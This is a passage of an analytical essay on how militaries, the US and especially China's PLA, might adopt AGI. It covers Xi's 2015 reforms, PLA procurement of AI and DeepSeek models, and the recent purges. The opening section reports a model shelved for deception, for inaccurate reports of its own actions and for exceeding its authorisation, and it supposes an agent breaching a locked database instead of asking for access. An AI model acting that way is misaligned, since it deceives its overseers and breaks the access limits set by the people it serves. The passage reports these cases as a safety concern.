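Even leaders who are willing to give an AGI broad access need to know that it will stay within its instructions. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model failed the company's own tests on this point. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately report what it had done, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). Saachi Jain, who runs safety systems at OpenAI, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

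OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after safety tests, not for lack of ability. The model had become better at complex tasks but worse at keeping to users' limits, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. It could carry on without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI was also trying to reduce what it calls "model laziness", when a model stops before finishing a job. Jain said it was hard to keep an agent within its limits while still letting it work through obstacles.

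Integration work makes this trade-off unusually sharp because much of the work is getting past obstacles, and the persistence that makes an agent useful for it can also make the agent dangerous. An agent locked out of a military database can ask the owner for access, which brings back the old delay, or find another way in, which would save weeks but might be a security breach.

Checking the agent's work is a safeguard, but it takes time. In the worked example, if a person has to check all of the AI's cognitive work, and checking takes a fifth as long as doing the work by hand, the checks add 9.6 months. The program then takes 60 months instead of 50 and is only 1.6 times as fast as before. A second AI could check the first, as in Bun's port, but leaders would then have to trust both.

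OpenAI was deciding on a public release without wartime pressure. A government that feared defeat might accept a model like this one, and Hegseth's strategy already ranks slowness as a bigger danger than imperfect alignment. Leaders can therefore choose not to wait until they trust a model. But as with skipping tests, this would leave the fault in place, and here the fault could be that an agent with access to many networks does not accurately report what it has done.

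A military can also lose trust in an agent when the underlying model changes. It gains confidence in a pilot over years because the same person is on every flight. GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than its predecessor at staying within its limits, so a good record with one model is not enough reason to trust the next. If new models arrive every few months and the Pentagon wants each one within 30 days, its staff will often work with an agent they have had little time to learn to trust.

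## China: whether a party-controlled military can be ordered to change faster

China might be the first state with AGI. Xi Jinping, who leads both the Communist Party and the armed forces, has much more power over his military than Pete Hegseth has over the Pentagon. No legislature will refuse him money, no court will side with a supplier against him, and he can remove any general who obstructs him. If the adoption lag came mainly from divided authority, the People's Liberation Army (PLA) should have avoided most of it.

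### An army that belongs to the party

The PLA answers to the party's Central Military Commission, a committee of about seven people that Xi chairs. According to a 2024 Pentagon report summarized in Dagens' *Chinese military leadership overhaul deepens*, the commission oversees weapons development, the structure of the forces and reforms to joint command. In the United States, the defense secretary, the services and Congress share these powers.

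State-owned conglomerates make most Chinese weapons. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) reports that they have historically won the overwhelming majority of military contracts, and that other firms faced barriers that were often insurmountable. Chinese leaders have been trying to bring the civilian and defense industries together since 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged arms makers to also produce civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced a policy called military-civil fusion in 2007. Under Xi, the policy aims to bring civilian technology into the PLA and make the conglomerates compete for contracts, and it has had mixed success over the past decade. State firms also have interests to protect, and four decades of orders have not overcome them.

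The party has also published target dates for modernizing the PLA, including 2027, the army's centenary. It aims to basically complete modernization by 2035 and to have a world-class force by 2049, according to Business Standard's *Zhang Youxia, top Chinese general purged after 'serious violations of law'* (2026). The 2035 date is twenty years after Xi began his main military reforms, so even the party seems to expect a long adoption lag. But these dates cover ships and nuclear missiles as well as software, and Xi could set an earlier one for AI.

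### Ten weeks and five years

Until 2015 the PLA had seven military regions, which the ground forces dominated. In a war it would have had to improvise headquarters that could command the army, navy and air force together. Four powerful departments in Beijing ran most of its administration. In late November 2015, Xi announced a plan to replace all of this.

| Date | Change | Time since the plan |
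|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2015 | Xi creates the Strategic Support Force, the Rocket Force and a separate army headquarters | 5 weeks |
| January 2016 | Fifteen smaller offices replace the four departments | 7 weeks |
| February 2016 | Five theater commands replace the seven regions | 10 weeks |
| January 2017 | A naval officer takes charge of a theater command for the first time | 14 months |
| November 2020 | The PLA issues its top-level doctrine for joint operations, on a trial basis | 5 years |
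| April 2024 | Xi abolishes the Strategic Support Force | 8 years 5 months |

The reform moved very quickly in its first ten weeks. The closest American equivalent, the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, which shifted power from the services to joint commanders, took more than four years of argument. Xi had an advantage that no American reformer has. The party had recently brought corruption cases against two retired vice chairmen of the commission, which probably made generals who stood to lose from the reform more hesitant to object.

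But in those weeks Xi mostly abolished, merged and renamed offices. The first five theater commanders all came from the ground forces, although the new commands were meant to reduce the army's dominance. New doctrine took five years to arrive. Since about 2015, military newspapers had been complaining of the "five incapables", meaning that some commanders could not judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or deal with surprises. They were still making the complaint years after the new headquarters opened. On his first day, a theater commander can order ships and aircraft to train together, but the officers running the exercise may have spent twenty years in a single service.

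The PLA has presumably improved since then. Its exercises have become more complex, and the theater commands have had a decade of practice, but how well they would work in a war is unknown.

The Strategic Support Force was perhaps the boldest part of the reform. It combined space, cyber and electronic warfare units from several of the old departments so that one organization could supply information to every theater. Xi later abolished it and divided its work among an Aerospace Force, a Cyberspace Force and an Information Support Force, all of which answer directly to the commission.

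Beijing gave no detailed explanation. The most likely one is that the merger had put another headquarters between the commission and the units without integrating them, although corruption may have played a part. The decision could also count in Xi's favor, because he got rid of a failed organization in a day, while the US Air Force still cannot retire the Global Hawk. But thousands of officers had spent eight years building procedures and careers around that organization. The Pentagon could make the same mistake with its Autonomous Warfare Command.

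### Who sells AI to the PLA

China publishes nothing like GAO's audits of weapons programs, so researchers study the notices that the PLA posts when it wants to buy something or has chosen a supplier. In records from 2020, CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, found 343 contracts for AI-related equipment in a sample of more than 66,000. McFaul and colleagues at CSET found 2,857 AI-related awards from 2023 and 2024. The two collections differ too much to calculate a growth rate from them. Within the newer one, awards made between May and December rose from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024.

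The 2,090 notices that list a value total only $535.5 million, roughly 0.1 percent of China's military spending over the two years. By comparison, the Pentagon's four AI contracts of mid-2025 had a combined ceiling of $800 million.

The awards went to 1,560 organizations. McFaul and colleagues looked more closely at the 338 that won at least two. Almost three-quarters of these were nontraditional vendors, their term for firms that report no state ownership. Most of these firms were founded after 2010.

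| Type of supplier | Total value | Average contract | Share of its bids that won |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | $242.9 million | $747,340 | 63% |
| Nontraditional vendors | $100.8 million | $170,048 | 61% |
| Universities and research institutes | $43.4 million | $161,438 | 61% |

McFaul and colleagues see the similar success rates as evidence against the idea that state firms face little competition. The evidence is weak because each notice names only the three most competitive bidders, so the rates leave out lower-ranked bidders. Ownership is also hard to establish. The most successful nontraditional vendor, iFlytek Digital, was a subsidiary of the speech-recognition company iFlytek until 2021, and iFlytek executives still appeared among its owners afterwards.

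Newcomers win many small contracts, but state firms' contracts are more than four times as large on average. Eleven of the top fifteen suppliers were state firms or research institutions with ties to the defense sector. Military-civil fusion has therefore given the PLA access to new suppliers without displacing the old ones.

Civilian universities have also benefited. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 14 AI-related defense contracts in two years, according to OODA Loop's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*. One was for a maritime "kill web", a network that connects sensors at sea to weapons.

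### Requests with short deadlines

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 PLA requests to suppliers from 2023 and 2024. Many had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and none were for major weapons systems. One was for a way to control more than 80 aircraft at once from over 200 miles away. Others were for routine work such as spotting unusual activity on a computer network.

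They interpret this as cheap experimentation, in which the PLA expects many projects to fail and wants to find out quickly which ones work. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* describes the same approach as a bet that small gains will add up. If so, the PLA avoids the American habit of fixing requirements years before anyone knows what is possible. But it has its own bureaucratic habits, such as excluding companies less than three years old from many of the requests, which is a strange rule for buying AI. The PLA nevertheless asks for models from DeepSeek, which was founded in 2023.

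Setting a deadline, as both these requests and Replicator did, does not show that anyone met it. Probasco and colleagues note that the documents do not show whether the projects produced anything the PLA adopted.

The PLA has been quick to ask for large language models. DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, and by that October the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* cited dozens of PLA procurement documents from the previous six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarizes later notices that two US House committees collected.

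| Date of notice | What the PLA wanted |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM models on a military office network |
| January 2026 | Servers for a command system, able to run Qwen and DeepSeek |
| May 2026 | Four model families on an internal network, to develop software and AI agents |
| July 2, 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen to draft medical records and assist clinical decisions |
| July 10, 2026 | DeepSeek for a cyber training range, to support "intelligent attack" |

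The committees identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. Their Republican chairmen want to restrict Chinese models in the United States, so they had a strong reason to mention one if they had found it.

These are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The PLA can put one on an isolated network without asking its maker, and so avoid a dispute over terms of use like the one the Pentagon had with Anthropic. This advantage might not extend to AGI, because a company that built it could keep it private. The party would then have to compel the company to provide access, which would probably be easier in China than in the United States.

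The PLA also needs chips to run the models. Tenders show that it sought advanced AI chips and computing equipment through a network of institutions and commercial firms between 2019 and 2025, according to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* (2026). A Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found that Chinese military researchers had used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train Chinese ones, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

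### The people who would carry out the order

Xi's power to remove people helped him reorganize the PLA in 2016. Since 2023 he has used it so often that few of the senior people who would manage a similar change are left. The American Conservative's *‘Zhang Shengmin Is Here to See You’* describes how investigators moved up from the Rocket Force and the arms industry to the Central Military Commission. In October 2026 the party's Central Committee confirmed the expulsion of 33 senior officials. Mann (2026), in *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers*, counts two of the commission's seven seats as still filled, one by Xi and the other by Zhang Shengmin, who became known for running the military's anti-corruption inspectorate.

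The casualties include people who ran the parts of the system that adoption depends on most.

| Official | Responsibility | Expulsion |
|---|---|---|
| Li Shangfu | Weapons procurement, then defense minister | June 2024 |
| Miao Hua | Personnel and political work | October 2025 |
| Liu Zhenli | Joint Staff Department, which oversees joint operations | September 2026 |
| Zhang Youxia | Weapons procurement, then the PLA's top general | September 2026 |

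The October expulsions also included former heads of two arms makers, China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation and China State Shipbuilding Corporation, according to Freedom Bunker's *Turning The Knife Inward* (2026), which cites a Bloomberg tally. Both companies are among the leading state suppliers of AI in McFaul and colleagues' data. The list also includes a former minister of industry and information technology, whose old ministry oversees seven universities that won 114 of the AI contracts.

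If these officials were corrupt, the PLA may have been paying for equipment that was overpriced or did not work, and removing the officials could help the military. Tian Shichen, a former defense ministry official who runs a Chinese think tank, argues in The Straits Times' *China’s purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026) that getting rid of corruption makes the forces more effective.

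Ruby Osman of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, accepts that the PLA has protected its routine operations from the turmoil. But she thinks upheaval on this scale would very likely cause problems for something as complex as a full war over Taiwan. She thinks Xi considers the disruption worthwhile because he expects it to bring discipline later. James Char, who studies the PLA in Singapore, expects modernization to continue under the second-line officers who have filled the vacancies.

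These views can be reconciled. A deputy can run a missile test or a patrol near Taiwan because both follow known procedures. Bringing AI into how a theater command fights would require officers from several services to agree on new methods and then stay in their posts long enough to make them work. CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026) notes that acting or unconfirmed officers, who are poorly placed to start anything that takes five years, appear to hold many senior roles.

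Fear probably affects buying as well. A Chinese official who gives a contract to an unfamiliar company might have to explain it to investigators looking for bribes, so a large state firm is the safe choice. The number of small awards to new vendors suggests that fear had not stopped the military from experimenting by the end of 2024, but most of the purge of the high command came later.

### Machines instead of officers

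Probasco and colleagues write that the PLA sees AI decision-support software as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps, whose judgment its leaders do not trust. The software would help commanders choose targets, allocate resources and predict events.

Party control should make adoption easier than in the United States in one respect. Horowitz expects militaries to adopt innovations that don't threaten powerful people's positions, and an AI that gave Beijing closer control of its commanders would strengthen the people who decide what to buy. An AGI might also let a small headquarters direct operations in detail without waiting for a generation of better officers.

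The first difficulty is that communications fail in war, and a unit that loses contact with headquarters needs someone able and willing to decide. Delta was useful in Ukraine because units were free to act on shared information, and that habit would be hard to teach in a military whose leaders distrust its officers. The second is that the party insists on absolute control of the PLA. It has just expelled its top general for disloyalty after knowing him for decades. It might therefore be slow to hand command functions to a system whose loyalty nobody knows how to verify, though a frightened leadership might do it anyway.

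The PLA has also had no major war in which to discover its mistakes since it fought Vietnam in 1979. Zhang Youxia was its most senior veteran of that fighting, and Liu Zhenli also saw combat against Vietnam. Chinese officers can study Ukraine and Iran, but doing so cannot show them whether their own data is accurate or their own crews trust the software.

China's best advantage is probably hardware. The PLA can buy drones and robots from a civilian industry that already makes them cheaply in large numbers. CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* mentions procurement documents for DJI drones and Unitree robotic dogs. American forces, which have to avoid Chinese components, pay much more. If AGI made it possible to build a new robotic force beside the old one, as happens in *AI 2027*, China could start with more of the necessary factories, and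 the PLA's untrained commanders would matter less.

### What outsiders cannot see

The evidence for all of this is much thinner than for the American cases. The notices exclude classified work, so they could miss the PLA's most important AI projects. They also record only what the PLA wanted or ordered, and a purchase can end up in storage, as the US Army's headsets did. *DeepSeek Powers China's Military Drones, Robot Dogs*, a Reuters investigation, could not establish whether all the products it found in patents and tenders existed, and how widely the PLA has deployed such systems is a state secret.

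Secrecy can make the PLA look better or worse than it is. Outsiders know about Replicator's shortfall because Pentagon officials talked about it, and about the unfilled posts in responsible AI because auditors counted them. If a Chinese program failed in the same way, outsiders would probably see only a confident announcement and a few contract notices, and they might see no sign of a program that succeeded.

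Char does not expect Xi to fill the commission until the party congress in late 2027. If a Chinese company built AGI before then, Xi could consult one other man and then order the PLA to adopt it, and the order might go out the same day. Many of the officers who received it would be new to their jobs and unsure of keeping them.
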